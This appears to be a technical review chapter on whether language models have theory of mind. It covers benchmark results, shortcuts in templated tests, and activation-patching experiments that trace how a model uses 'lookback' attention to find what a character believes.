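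### What word statistics and training can produce

If models pass these tests by learning which words tend to follow which, their word probabilities should show how far such learning can go. According to *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks*, if a model's probabilities fully predict how people answer a false-belief task, exposure to language could in principle be enough to produce the human ability. Something else probably contributes if what the character saw still helps to predict people's answers after accounting for those probabilities.

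Trott and colleagues applied this test to their 41 open-weight models. For every model, adding what the character knew to the model's probabilities predicted people's answers better than the probabilities alone. The best model's probabilities accounted for 26% of the variation in people's answers between items. Word statistics in these models therefore did not explain how strongly people respond to what a character has seen. They could explain the effect of the word "thinks", which was no larger in people than in many of the models.

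Larger models tended to be more accurate, by about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. The amount of training text and further training to follow instructions had no clear independent effect. The trend was loose, since the best model had 13 billion parameters and the largest in the main sample had 32 billion. The best model scored about 8 points below people, so the study does not rule out that much larger models would close the gap through the same kind of learning.

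Training aimed at the tests raises scores much faster. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, trained small Qwen2.5 models on 3,200 questions by reinforcement learning. The models had to write their reasoning before answering, but they were rewarded only for the right format and the right answer. A model with 1.5 billion parameters improved from 41% to 79% on Hi-ToM, a test of nested beliefs on which GPT-4o scored 69%. Its responses became 88% shorter, and it often repeated the answer where the reasoning should have been. Fine-tuning the same model on correct answers, without written reasoning, brought it to 80.5%.

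Hi-ToM's stories come from templates, which may help to explain this. In one story, characters leave a playroom one after another while someone keeps moving a tangerine. The question asks where Oliver thinks Chloe thinks Lily thinks Avery thinks it is. A reader can answer correctly by finding which of the four left first, Chloe, and naming where the tangerine was at that moment. The same rule would work with three levels of nesting or five. Lu and colleagues did not show that their models used it, but a rule of this kind would explain why models trained on at most three levels did so well on four. Even the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, went from 24% to 86% on four-level questions. A simpler shortcut works on ExploreToM's yes-or-no questions. A model that always says "yes" gets about 85% of them right, because "yes" is the right answer to 22% of all ExploreToM questions and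 "no" to only 4%.

A model can compute a character's belief in its layers without writing anything down, so short responses do not prove shallow processing. A larger model's written reasoning did contain useful information. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the four-level questions rose from 30.5% to 92% when Lu and colleagues gave it the reasoning of a seven-billion-parameter model, and it still reached 77% when they removed the concluding sentence. The experiment shows that high accuracy does not require a written account of anyone's beliefs, but it does not show what the small models computed internally.

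### Reasoning models in 2026

Reasoning models such as GPT-5 are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem in writing before they answer. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested several of them on altered stories. Ullman's originals had been online for years, so they wrote a new story for each of his principles. They also ran Claude with its reasoning switched on and off. The reasoning models were consistently more robust to the changes. De Haan and colleagues attribute this to a more reliable search for the right answer and doubt that the models have acquired a new way of reasoning about minds. Whatever the cause, Ullman's alterations are much weaker evidence against these models than they were against GPT-3.5.

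Extra reasoning does not always help. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes experiments on Hi-ToM and two other tests in which accuracy tended to fall as the written reasoning grew longer. This might be because harder questions take more words, but giving a model a larger reasoning budget could also lower its score, and nobody yet knows why.

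Researchers have also turned to tests that require a model to act. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation (2026)*, models had to plan actions that would lead others to hold particular beliefs, without using conversation to persuade them. GPT-5 completed about 80% of the tasks, more than the human participants did, though changes of context affected it more than them. Its errors on ordinary questions about beliefs did not predict which of these tasks it would fail. Van Duijn and colleagues warn that a model may also predict correctly but act wrongly, for example by predicting that its opponent will play rock and then playing scissors. They judge that leading models now match people on many question-and-answer tests, but that early claims of spontaneous theory of mind have not survived adversarial testing.

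### When people fail too

Ullman assumed that his changes would be trivial for people. Strachan and colleagues gave stories altered in this way to 757 adults, who failed on half of the alterations. This weakens the argument that models lack theory of mind because such changes make them fail, since nobody would conclude the same about those adults. But Hu and colleagues point out that the models of the time did significantly worse than people.

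Some of the difficulty has little to do with reasoning about minds. To answer the transparent-bag question, a reader has to work out that Sam can see the popcorn through the clear plastic, and then give that more weight than the label. *Understanding Large Language Models* describes later work in which spelling out such physical consequences corrected many of the models' errors. Those models could evidently use the information once they had it, so their mistakes came partly from failing to infer it.

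Written stories also contain hints that a live scene would not. Readers expect a writer to mention things for a reason, so a sentence about Sam reading the label suggests that the label matters. Hu and colleagues, who include Ullman, therefore want researchers to measure human performance on altered stories and to add controls for the other skills these stories require, similar to BigToM's controls, which separate a change that matters from one that doesn't. They also recommend using open models that stay fixed. A company can train a closed model on the stories it failed, which raises its score without necessarily changing how it works.

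### Matching answers and matching computations

Ullman had already proposed a resolution to Kosinski's dilemma. He argued that a test can be valid for children and still mislead us about a machine, because we judge minds partly by what we know of how they work. For example, a recorded voice that says "have a nice day" isn't being friendly, though a person who says it may be.

Hu and colleagues distinguish between behaviour-matching and computation-matching. A model matches human behaviour if, given the same observed action, it attributes the same mental state to the character as a person would. Most of the evidence for theory of mind in models is of this kind. A model matches human computation if it gets from the action to the mental state by the same kind of process as a person. Hu and colleagues compare this to multiplication, where a table of stored products can give the same answers as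 someone who knows the method. Adversarial stories test the process indirectly, since two processes that give the same answers on familiar stories may give different answers on strange ones.

Hu and colleagues think research should concentrate on the computation, but psychologists disagree about which computation people use. People may have something like a theory of how beliefs and desires cause actions, and use it to infer the beliefs and desires behind the actions they see. They may instead imagine what they would do themselves, or read mental states fairly directly from visible cues. Experiments on a model's activations can therefore identify the process the model uses without establishing whether people use the same one.

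## CausalToM and the method of swapping activations

Researchers need pairs of stories that differ in one controlled way to trace a model's answer to particular activations. Prakash and colleagues, who presented their lookback experiments at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, also needed stories that open-weight models reliably get right, because they wanted to know how a model succeeds. Most theory-of-mind tests were too hard for these models. BigToM was the only existing set that met both requirements, but it did not let them vary the stories enough.

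The events in a BigToM story are connected, so changing one can make the rest incoherent. In one story, for example, a gate releases the water from a flood, and the later events make no sense if the gate stays closed. Prakash and colleagues also wanted to vary things that BigToM holds fixed, such as which character goes with which object. They therefore wrote CausalToM, a simpler set of stories in which they could change any character, object or state without changing anything else.

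### Bob, Carla and two containers

Each CausalToM story has two characters, and each character puts one object into one state, for example by filling a bottle with beer. A full prompt looks like this, with the wording slightly condensed:

| Part of the prompt | Text |
|---|---|
| Instructions | 1. Track what each character believes. 2. Characters form a belief only by doing something themselves or by being able to observe it. 3. They have no beliefs about a container and its contents if they cannot observe them. 4. Answer only with what is in the container, going by the belief of the character in the question. 5. If that character has no belief about the container, answer "unknown". 6. Do not answer with a character or a container. |
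| Story | Bob and Carla work in a busy restaurant. To complete an order, Bob takes an opaque bottle and fills it with beer. Then Carla takes an opaque cup and fills it with coffee. |
| The question | What does Bob believe the bottle contains? |

The prompt ends with "Answer:", and the right continuation is "beer". If the question were about the cup, the right answer would be "unknown", because Bob did not fill the cup and nothing in the story suggests that he saw Carla do it. The containers are opaque, so he cannot see what is inside, whereas Sam could see into Ullman's transparent bag.

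In the other setting, the story goes on to state who can see whom, for example "Bob can observe Carla's actions. Carla cannot observe Bob's actions." These two sentences change the right answer to one of the four possible questions:

| Question | No visibility sentences | Bob can observe Carla, but not the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Bob, bottle | beer | beer |
| Bob, cup | unknown | coffee |
| Carla, bottle | unknown | unknown |
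| Carla, cup | coffee | coffee |

CausalToM has four templates, one without visibility sentences and three with them, and each template has four types of question. A program fills the slots from lists of 103 characters, 21 objects and 23 states. If every combination is allowed, there are over two billion ways to fill one template. A model is therefore very unlikely to have memorised the stories, though it could have learned their form, which hardly varies.

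Prakash and colleagues tested fifteen models, each on ten runs of 100 questions per setting. The table shows the share of right answers for some of these models. "Instruct" marks a model that its developer trained further to follow instructions.

| Model | No visibility sentences | Visibility sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | 0.88 | 0.97 |
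| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.87 | 0.43 |
| OLMo-2-32B-Instruct | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.72 | 0.31 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.53 | 0.39 |

Only the top three models scored above 80% in both settings, and the experiments used those three. All of them date from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence of what models can do now.

The scores also depend on how well a model follows the prompt. Qwen2.5-14B scored less than half as well on the visibility questions without its instruction training. Llama-2-7B, a small, older model, got about 1% right in both settings. If the four question types are equally common, a model that always answered "unknown" would get half of the no-visibility questions right, so Llama-2-7B was probably not answering in the required form.

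### What the stories leave out

The instructions state how beliefs form, so a model can apply rules 2 and 3 like the rules of a game, without having to know that people believe what they see. It also doesn't have to notice that the situation calls for thinking about someone's mind, which Wagner and colleagues consider half of theory of mind.

CausalToM tests only forward belief, one of BigToM's three inferences. Bob has a goal (completing an order), but no answer depends on it, and the questions don't cover what he will do next or what his behaviour reveals about his beliefs.

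CausalToM also leaves out false beliefs, though this is an inference from its design and Prakash and colleagues don't point it out. Each container gets one drink, and nobody replaces it, so the right answer is always either what the container really holds or "unknown", as the table of four questions shows. Characters such as Bob and Carla can therefore lack a belief but can't hold a false one, unlike Sally, who believes that the marble is in the basket when it is in the box.

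Prakash and colleagues conclude that they have mapped how models process both partial knowledge and false beliefs, but the CausalToM experiments support only the claim about partial knowledge. Evidence for the claim about false beliefs has to come from their smaller set of experiments on BigToM, or from tests in which a character's belief differs from reality, such as the painted cups of Steele and colleagues.

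Without visibility sentences, the task is simpler still. A reader could answer every question by finding the sentence that mentions both the character and the container and giving the drink in it, or answering "unknown" if there is no such sentence. The same procedure would work if the question were "What did Bob put in the bottle?" A model that does this tracks which words belong together, a skill that is necessary for tracking beliefs but not specific to it.

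### Copying one run into another

The basic experiment is an interchange intervention, also known as activation patching. It uses a counterfactual pair, meaning an original prompt and a second prompt that differs in a controlled way. In one pair, the original story is about David and Carla. David fills the bottle with beer, and the question is what Bob believes the bottle contains. Bob is not in the story, so the right answer is "unknown". In the counterfactual story, Bob fills the bottle, and the right answer is "beer".

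The researchers run the model on the counterfactual prompt and save its residual-stream vectors. They then run it on the original prompt, replacing the vector at one layer and token with the saved vector from the same layer and token. The remaining layers run as usual. If the answer changes from "unknown" to "beer", the copied vector held information about Bob that the original run lacked, and later layers used it. By repeating this for many layers and tokens, the researchers can map where that information is at each stage.

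This use of swaps is called causal mediation analysis because it looks for the intermediate states through which a change in the input affects the output. Jesse Vig and colleagues used it in 2020 to trace gender bias through the layers of a transformer, according to *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026). On CausalToM, the method showed that information about the character and container in the question reaches the final token first, and information about the drink replaces it in later layers.

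Such a map shows where information relevant to the answer is, but not what that information is. The vector at "Bob" might hold his name, his place in the order of characters, or the fact that he filled the bottle.

### Testing an algorithm

To find out what a vector holds, Prakash and colleagues first propose an algorithm that the model might be following, then check whether swaps affect the model as they would affect the algorithm. They write the algorithm as a causal model. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, define this as a set of variables, each with a function that computes its value from the values of others. A simplified algorithm for CausalToM needs only two steps:

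$$K = \text{the position of the matching drink (1 or 2)}, \qquad Y = S_K.$$

Here $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the drinks in the order the story mentions them, and $Y$ is the answer. The full algorithm also has codes for the order of the characters and objects. Prakash and colleagues call all of these codes ordering IDs.

A counterfactual pair from their conference slides, *LLMs use Lookbacks to solve simple Theory of Mind tasks*, shows how the test works. Both prompts ask what Carla believes the cup contains:

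| | First sentence | Second sentence | $K$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Bob fills a bottle with beer | Carla fills a cup with coffee | 2 | coffee |
| Counterfactual | Carla fills a cup with tea | Bob fills a bottle with water | 1 | tea |

Now the researchers copy the vector at the final token, the colon after "Answer", from the counterfactual run into the original run. What the model should answer depends on what that vector holds at the chosen layer:

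| What the copied vector holds | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the answer yet | coffee |
| The answer itself | tea |
| The position of the answer, $K$ | beer |

The last row follows from running the algorithm on the original story with $K$ set to 1 instead of 2. The first drink in that story is beer, so $S_1$ is "beer".

In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, swaps in the middle layers consistently produced "beer", and swaps in the last layers produced "tea". "Beer" is much stronger evidence because it is the answer to neither prompt. The original run would have answered "coffee". The counterfactual story never mentions beer, so the copied vector cannot have contained the word. To answer "beer", the model had to combine a reference from one story with a drink from the other. Disruption alone does not explain the result, because a model choosing at random between the two drinks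 in the original story would have answered "beer" only about half the time.

The answer "tea" is less informative. The model chooses its next word using only the final token's vector after the last layer, so copying that vector must produce the counterfactual answer. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves this for any point through which everything that affects the output must pass. The same would happen in a model that followed a completely different algorithm. The informative result is the layer at which "tea" first appears.

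Even the answer "beer" doesn't show which position the swapped activations encode. Carla, the cup and the tea all come first in the counterfactual story, so a code for the position of any of the three would lead the model to the first sentence of the original story. Telling them apart requires other story pairs, in which only some of the positions change.

The score for such an experiment is interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA. For $n$ pairs of an original prompt $o_i$ and a counterfactual prompt $c_i$,

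$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\,\mathcal{L}_{h \leftarrow h(c_i)}(o_i) = \mathcal{H}_{K \leftarrow K(c_i)}(o_i)\,\right].$$

$\mathcal{L}$ is the language model, run on the original prompt with the vector $h$ copied from the counterfactual run. $\mathcal{H}$ is the algorithm, run on the same prompt with $K$ copied in the same way. The bracket is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they don't. If the model answers "beer" in 76 of 80 such pairs, the IIA is 0.95. When swaps in the network and the matching swaps in the algorithm always have the same effect, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, a correct description that leaves out detail.

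### Isolating part of a vector

A residual-stream vector contains many kinds of information, so copying all of it may copy more than $K$. Prakash and colleagues therefore also look for a subspace that contains $K$ and little else, using desiderata-based component masking, a method several of them had helped develop.

They collect the vectors at one layer and token from 500 prompts and compute their singular vectors, a set of perpendicular directions that together describe the whole collection. Each direction gets a weight $m_j$ between 0 and 1, and these weights form the mask. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

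$$-\,\text{logit}(\text{answer that the algorithm predicts}) + \lambda \sum_j m_j.$$

The logit is the model's raw score for a word, so the first term rewards a mask that makes the model more likely to say "beer". The second term charges for every direction in use, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the price. After training, the researchers round each weight to 0 or 1. If $W$ is the projection onto the directions that remain, the vector that goes into the original run is

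$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} = W\,\mathbf{h}_{c} + (I - W)\,\mathbf{h}_{o}.$$

The selected directions take their values from the counterfactual run, and the others keep their original values. Suppose there were only two directions, with values (2, 5) in the original run and (7, 1) in the counterfactual run. A mask that selects only the first direction would produce (7, 5).

Training rewards a mask for producing the answer the researchers hope to see, so the mask could learn to produce "beer" without finding the directions that the model normally uses to produce it. Tanyel and Ayvaz examined this risk in a related method, distributed alignment search, which learns new directions instead of choosing from a fixed list. On one benchmark, copying only the parts it learned typically affected the output two to three times as much as copying the whole vector.

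Swapping part of a vector can have a larger effect than swapping all of it because some directions can counteract others. When a vector is split into perpendicular directions, the effects of swapping each one add up to approximately the effect of swapping the whole vector. If three directions contribute 0.9, 0.4 and −0.3, the whole swap has an effect of 1.0. Leaving out the third raises it to 1.3, although the network itself never leaves it out. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that most of the excess disappeared when they trained the method to match a target effect instead of rewarding larger ones. They did not test masks, but the training objective above also rewards larger effects.

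Patching along a learned direction can change the output even when patching the whole vector does not. Suppose each vector has two numbers, the two stories' vectors differ by 1 in the first number only, and the output depends only on the second. Copying both numbers from one story to the other leaves the output unchanged. Copying only along the diagonal between them shifts each number by 0.5, which changes the output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) reports a real case in which patching along a single direction activated a dormant pathway in the model, though other researchers dispute that interpretation.

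Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend comparing any learned swap with a swap of the whole vector, which requires no training. Prakash and colleagues report both for Llama-3-70B-Instruct. The "beer" result appears with both, so it does not depend on the mask. For the other two models, they lacked the computing power to train masks and swapped only whole vectors, so the evidence that these codes occupy small subspaces comes only from Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

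### How much a high score shows

Each experiment used 80 pairs. At 95% confidence, the true rate of disagreement with the algorithm could still be nearly 4% even if all 80 pairs agree, and an observed IIA of 0.90 is compatible with a true value from about 0.81 to 0.95. That is precise enough for effects as large as these. But the pairs all come from a few templates, so these margins apply only to stories of the same kind. *PLOT* (2026) notes more generally that a high IIA supports the proposed match on the pairs tested but does not prove that the match is exact.

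The researchers also used only questions that the model had answered correctly, which excluded just 5% to 8% of questions for Llama-3-70B-Instruct. The experiments therefore show how the model succeeds, but not whether its errors come from a failure of the same process or from a different process.

An average can also hide a pattern in the failures, which is why *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) criticises IIA. An IIA of 0.75 could mean that the algorithm's failures are scattered across question types, or that it always fails on one of four question types and never on the others. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) objects that IIA requires researchers to propose an algorithm before they have studied the model. A high score is then evidence for their algorithm over alternatives that would have given different answers, but not over alternatives nobody has considered.

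Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. To swap a variable, researchers must first decide how the network's activations correspond to it. They do this with an alignment map, which re-describes the activations in new coordinates. They then swap some of these coordinates and convert the result back. Sutter and colleagues prove under fairly mild assumptions that if the map can be any reversible function, *any* algorithm for a task fits *any* network that solves the task.

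The two most important of those assumptions are that every layer keeps different inputs distinct and has some possible activation for each output. An unrestricted map can then work as a lookup table. It assigns each activation the value the algorithm would have at that point, and after the swap it converts the result into an activation that yields the required answer. The algorithm fits perfectly, but only because the map does all the computation.

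Sutter and colleagues also showed that such maps can be learned in practice. In one example of their task, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to supply Juana's name. They trained flexible, non-linear maps on the smaller members of Pythia, a family of open-weight models. The maps reached an IIA of 100% even on models with random parameters. Those models had learned nothing and could not solve the task, so the perfect score is not evidence that they use any particular method to solve it.

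The lookback experiments allow much less of this freedom. Copying a whole vector requires no learned map. The mask can only keep or drop directions from a fixed list, which is stricter than the linear maps that Sutter and colleagues tested, since those could rotate the activations freely. Even so, as the largest model in their study, with 410 million parameters, learned the task, the linear maps' IIA rose roughly in step with its accuracy, while the most flexible map scored close to 100% from the start. Sutter and colleagues were inclined to take this as support for linear maps but could not justify that view formally. They also noted that the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, which suggests that these maps too can learn part of the task.

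Atticus Geiger, who also co-wrote the lookback paper, and colleagues reply to the theorem. They accept that a network may, in a minimal sense, implement a great many algorithms. But in their view an algorithm *explains* a network's behaviour only if it helps to predict what the network will do with new inputs, and they warn that learned masks may fit only the narrow range of inputs used to train them. The flexible maps do badly by this standard. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, its IIA was low.

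Prakash and colleagues trained each mask in the lookback experiments on 80 examples and validated it on 80 more from the same counterfactual datasets. On BigToM, a harder test, swapping whole vectors gave similar results at similar layers, which is good evidence that the model uses the same kind of code for both sets of stories. But the subspaces differed significantly, so a mask trained on CausalToM shows where the model keeps the code in CausalToM stories, but not where it keeps the code in every story.

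Control interventions test whether a swap would produce the predicted answer regardless of how the model works. In one experiment, Prakash and colleagues swapped the vectors at the characters and containers, which under their algorithm hold the codes that the model later uses to find the right drink. When they let the vectors at the drinks update as well, the codes there changed along with the ones in the question, so the two still matched and the algorithm's answer stayed the same. When they held the drinks' vectors at their original values, the codes no longer matched as before, and the algorithm's answer switched to the other drink. The model switched reliably only when the drinks' vectors stayed fixed, whereas a swap that simply pushed it towards the other drink should have changed its answer in both cases.

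## How binding and answer lookbacks find what a character believes

A model has to produce "beer" at the colon after "Answer", but the word appears many tokens earlier, in the story. An attention head can bring it forward only if information at the colon matches information at "beer". Prakash and colleagues conclude that Llama-3-70B-Instruct does this by matching references it stored while processing the story, and that it needs two consecutive retrievals to get the drink.

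### The parts of a lookback

A lookback begins with a source reference, which is information that identifies something in the text, such as a code for "the first character". Attention copies this reference to two other tokens. One copy, the address, goes to a token that also holds the payload, which is information the model may need later. The other copy, the pointer, goes to a later token, where the model will need the payload.

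A cloakroom works in much the same way. The attendant writes the same number on two tags, pins one to a coat and gives the other to the coat's owner. The number is the source reference, the tag on the coat is the address, the owner's tag is the pointer, and the coat is the payload. The owner's tag doesn't describe the coat, but the attendant can use it to find the coat.

An attention head matches the pointer to the address by computing its query from the pointer and its key from the address. Both are copies of the same reference, so training can shape the head's matrices to give this pair a large dot product, and most of the attention weight then goes to the token with the address. The head copies the payload from there to the token with the pointer. Programmers call this step dereferencing, because in a language such as C a pointer holds a value's location and the program must follow it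 to get the value.

### From "Bob" and "bottle" to "beer"

In the story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The question is "What does Bob believe the bottle contains?" The proposed algorithm answers it in four steps.

1. The model gives every character, object and drink an ordering ID, a code for whether it came first or second among its kind. Bob, the bottle and the beer are first, and Carla, the cup and the coffee are second. Prakash and colleagues stress that the ID doesn't depend on the word, so in a story about other people, whoever comes first gets the same code as Bob.
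2. Attention copies the IDs of Bob and the bottle to the word "beer", which also has an ID of its own. "Beer" is the last of the three words, so it is the only one that can collect information from both of the others. In the same way, "coffee" collects the IDs of Carla and the cup.
3. In the question, "Bob" and "bottle" pick up the IDs of their earlier occurrences, and copies of both IDs move on to the colon. Together they form the pointer "first character, first object". It matches the address at "beer", and the head fetches the payload, which is the drink's ID. This is the binding lookback.
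4. The colon now holds "first drink", which is itself a reference. The model uses it as a second pointer, matches it to the same ID at "beer", and fetches the word. This is the answer lookback.

The payload of the binding lookback therefore becomes the pointer of the answer lookback:

| | Binding lookback | Answer lookback |
|---|---|---|
| Source reference | IDs of the character and the object | ID of the drink |
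| Address, at "beer" | copies of the IDs of Bob and the bottle | copy of the drink's ID |
| Pointer, at the colon | copies of the same two IDs, by way of the question | the drink's ID, from the binding lookback |
| Payload | the drink's ID | the word "beer" |

As a short program, with the two sentences of the story numbered 1 and 2:

```
# While processing the story
for i in (1, 2):
    address[i]  = (character_ID[i], object_ID[i])
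    drink_ID[i] = i

# At the question
pointer = (ID of the character asked about, ID of the object asked about)

# Binding lookback
find i such that address[i] == pointer
answer_pointer = drink_ID[i]

# Answer lookback
find j such that drink_ID[j] == answer_pointer
answer = drink[j]
```

If the question is what Bob believes the *cup* contains, the pointer is "first character, second object", which matches neither address. The right answer is "unknown", but the program above has no line that produces it, and neither does the longer pseudocode in an earlier version of the paper. A programmer could easily add one, but this is less simple for a transformer because attention doesn't test whether two things are equal. Suppose each matching ID adds 3 to a head's scaled score, and the head attends only to the two drinks. For Bob and the bottle, "beer" scores 6 and "coffee" 0, so "beer" gets 99.8%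 of the weight. For Bob and the cup, each drink matches on one ID and scores 3, so the head returns an even blend of both drinks' IDs. The algorithm leaves out the further step needed to turn this failed match into "unknown".

### Storing references before the question

The model processes the story before the question, so it can't prepare every possible answer. But a few references stored at each drink will help it answer many questions about Bob, Carla, the bottle or the cup.

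One-way attention also limits what the vector at each word can contain. Bob's name comes before the drink, so the vector at "Bob" cannot contain "beer". But it can contain an address that a later token associates with the drink, as *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) points out. Failing to find "beer" at "Bob" therefore doesn't show that "Bob" plays no part in the retrieval.

If this explanation is right, a model that gets the question first should store something different. Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, tested this with a simpler task on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The model had to pick an item of a given type, such as a fruit, from a list. When the question followed the list, a small group of attention heads, acting at the end of the prompt, searched the list for that item. Copying those heads' queries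 from a prompt that asked for a fruit into one that asked for a vehicle made the model choose the fruit in 86% of cases.

When the question came first, the same swap had almost no effect. The model seemed to mark each item as a match or not as it went through the list, then pick the marked one. To check this, Sen Sharma and colleagues put the mark on an item that matched neither prompt's question, and the model chose that item. CausalToM always puts the question last, so the lookback experiments show what models do with that order. With the question first, a model might mark the right drink as soon as the drink appears, without needing ordering IDs.

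Lookbacks resemble induction heads, a kind of attention head that Elhage and colleagues identified in 2021. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) explains that an induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the token that followed it more likely. If "A B" occurred earlier and the current token is "A", the head promotes "B". This would not retrieve Bob's beer, because the current token is a colon and the prompt also has colons after "Story" and "Question". An induction head would promote the words that followed those colons, "Bob" or "What".

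Prakash and colleagues call the difference between induction heads and lookbacks fundamental. An induction head depends on a copy of "A" at the token right after it, and the second "A" matches that copy only because it is the same word. In a lookback, attention copies the reference both to the token that holds the payload and to the token that will use the payload, and these can be any distance from the source. The final step is much the same in both mechanisms. A query matches a copy at an earlier token, and the head retrieves other information from that token.

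### The answer lookback: swaps at the colon

Llama-3-70B-Instruct has 80 layers, and the researchers repeated each swap layer by layer. The answer lookback explains the swap at the colon between the two stories about Carla's cup, where the right answer is "coffee" in the original and "tea" in the counterfactual. An answer of "beer" indicates that the swap copied the pointer, "first drink", while "tea" indicates that it copied the payload.

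Swaps between layers 34 and 52 produced "beer" in nearly every case, and swaps after layer 56 produced "tea". The model therefore seems to replace the reference with the word between layers 52 and 56.

The result also explains why the algorithm has two retrievals. For about 18 layers, the colon holds a reference to the drink. The binding lookback already reads from the token "beer", so it could have fetched the word directly, but then the colon would have gone straight from holding no answer to holding the drink, and no layer would have produced "beer" in this experiment.

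This pair also counts against two other kinds of pointer, because only a pointer based on order leads to "beer". *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) defines these two kinds and finds that models use both in longer lists. A lexical pointer contains the name that the question asks about. Both questions here are about Carla and the cup, so a lexical pointer would have led to Carla's drink in the original story, and the answer would have stayed "coffee". A reflexive pointer refers directly to the word it should retrieve. That word is "tea", which isn't in the original story, so the pointer would have found nothing.

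Masks narrowed both results to small subspaces of the 8,192-dimensional vector. Swapping 20 directions was enough to transfer the pointer, and swapping 33 transferred the payload.

### The binding lookback: swaps inside the story

The next experiment looked for the address and payload of the binding lookback, which should both be at the drinks. The counterfactual story has the same two sentences in reverse order, so Carla's coffee comes first, and the question is still about Carla and the cup. The researchers replaced the vector at "beer" in the original run with the vector at "beer" in the counterfactual run, and did the same for "coffee". The words therefore stay where they are and only the IDs change:

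| | IDs at "beer" | IDs at "coffee" |
|---|---|---|
| Before the swap | character 1, object 1, drink 1 | character 2, object 2, drink 2 |
| After the swap | character 2, object 2, drink 2 | character 1, object 1, drink 1 |

The question's pointer is still "second character, second object", which used to lead to "coffee" and should now lead to "beer". The answers matched this prediction best when the swap was made between layers 33 and 38. Swaps in the early layers did not have this effect, presumably because the vectors there contained the words but not yet the IDs.

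The upper limit is harder to explain. By the later thirties, the colon should already hold "second drink". A swap at layer 45 would then be too late to affect the binding lookback, but the answer lookback would not have happened yet, and the ID "second drink" would now be at "beer". According to the algorithm, swaps up to about layer 52 should therefore still change the answer to "beer". But the effect was strongest only up to layer 38, which suggests that the answer lookback also depends on something this swap doesn't change.

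For the source references, Prakash and colleagues replaced the vectors at the story's characters and objects with those from a counterfactual story. That story listed the characters and objects in the opposite order and used two new drinks, so the swapped vectors could not have carried "beer" or "coffee". After the swap, "Carla" and "cup" carry the codes for "first", and "Bob" and "bottle" carry the codes for "second".

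This is the swap that reliably changes the answer only if the drinks' vectors stay frozen. Otherwise the pointer and the address change together, as if someone had renumbered a coat's tag and its owner's tag alike, and the owner still gets the right coat. In the table, "1, 1" stands for "first character, first object":

| | Pointer | Address at "beer" | Address at "coffee" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
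| No swap | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | coffee |
| Swap, drinks free to update | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | coffee |
| Swap, drinks frozen | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | beer |

With the drinks frozen, swaps between layers 20 and 34 changed the answer to "beer". Changing the originals after layer 34 no longer had this effect, apparently because the copies had already reached the question and the colon.

These swaps all move the character and the object together, but other experiments moved them separately, starting from questions whose right answer is "unknown", such as the one about Bob and the cup. Swapping only the characters' IDs, with the objects' IDs and the drinks frozen, turns the pointer from "first character, second object" into "second character, second object", which has a match. The answer changed from "unknown" to a drink. Changing the ID at either the character's name or the object's name in the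 question had the same effect. The pointer therefore has a character part and an object part, which pass through the words of the question before reaching the colon. These experiments also show that the model's "unknown" answer depends on whether the two parts fit together, though the algorithm doesn't specify how.

In order of layers, the main results are:

| Layers | Swapped tokens | What the swap seems to change |
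|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | the story's characters and objects, with the drinks frozen | source references of the binding lookback |
| 33–38 | the drinks | address and payload of the binding lookback |
| 34–52 | the colon | pointer of the answer lookback |
| after 56 | the colon | payload of the answer lookback |

### From locations to an algorithm

The experiments show where certain information is at each stage, and that changing it changes the answer in a specific, predictable way. The researchers infer that attention heads connect these places by matching two copies of one reference. This inference is well supported, but a swap replaces what goes into a layer and the researchers then look at the answer, so they don't observe the match itself.

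Prakash and colleagues measured how strongly each head's query matrix responds to the 20 directions that carry the answer pointer, and how strongly its value matrix responds to the 33 directions that carry the payload. In both cases the strongest heads were in the later layers, where the answer lookback should take place. These measurements show that those heads could read the pointer and move the payload, but not that they attend to "beer" because its ID matches.

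In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) looked at the match more directly in two smaller models, Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 3-4B Instruct. Their prompts put nine objects in nine boxes and asked, for example, which box the jam was in. They selected heads that tended to attend to the right box, then compared how queries and keys vary together when the box and the object in the question have the same place in the order and when they don't. The difference isolates the directions a head uses to match on order, and there were usually only two or three of them.

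To test these directions, Lee and colleagues exchanged the order components of two boxes' keys, and some of the head's attention moved to the wrong box. When they also exchanged the components that depend on the object's name, most of the attention moved there. Exchanging components along random directions had almost no effect. So attention heads in these models match on order, as a lookback requires, but order explains only part of where they attend. The prompts about boxes have no characters, so the experiment did not test beliefs.

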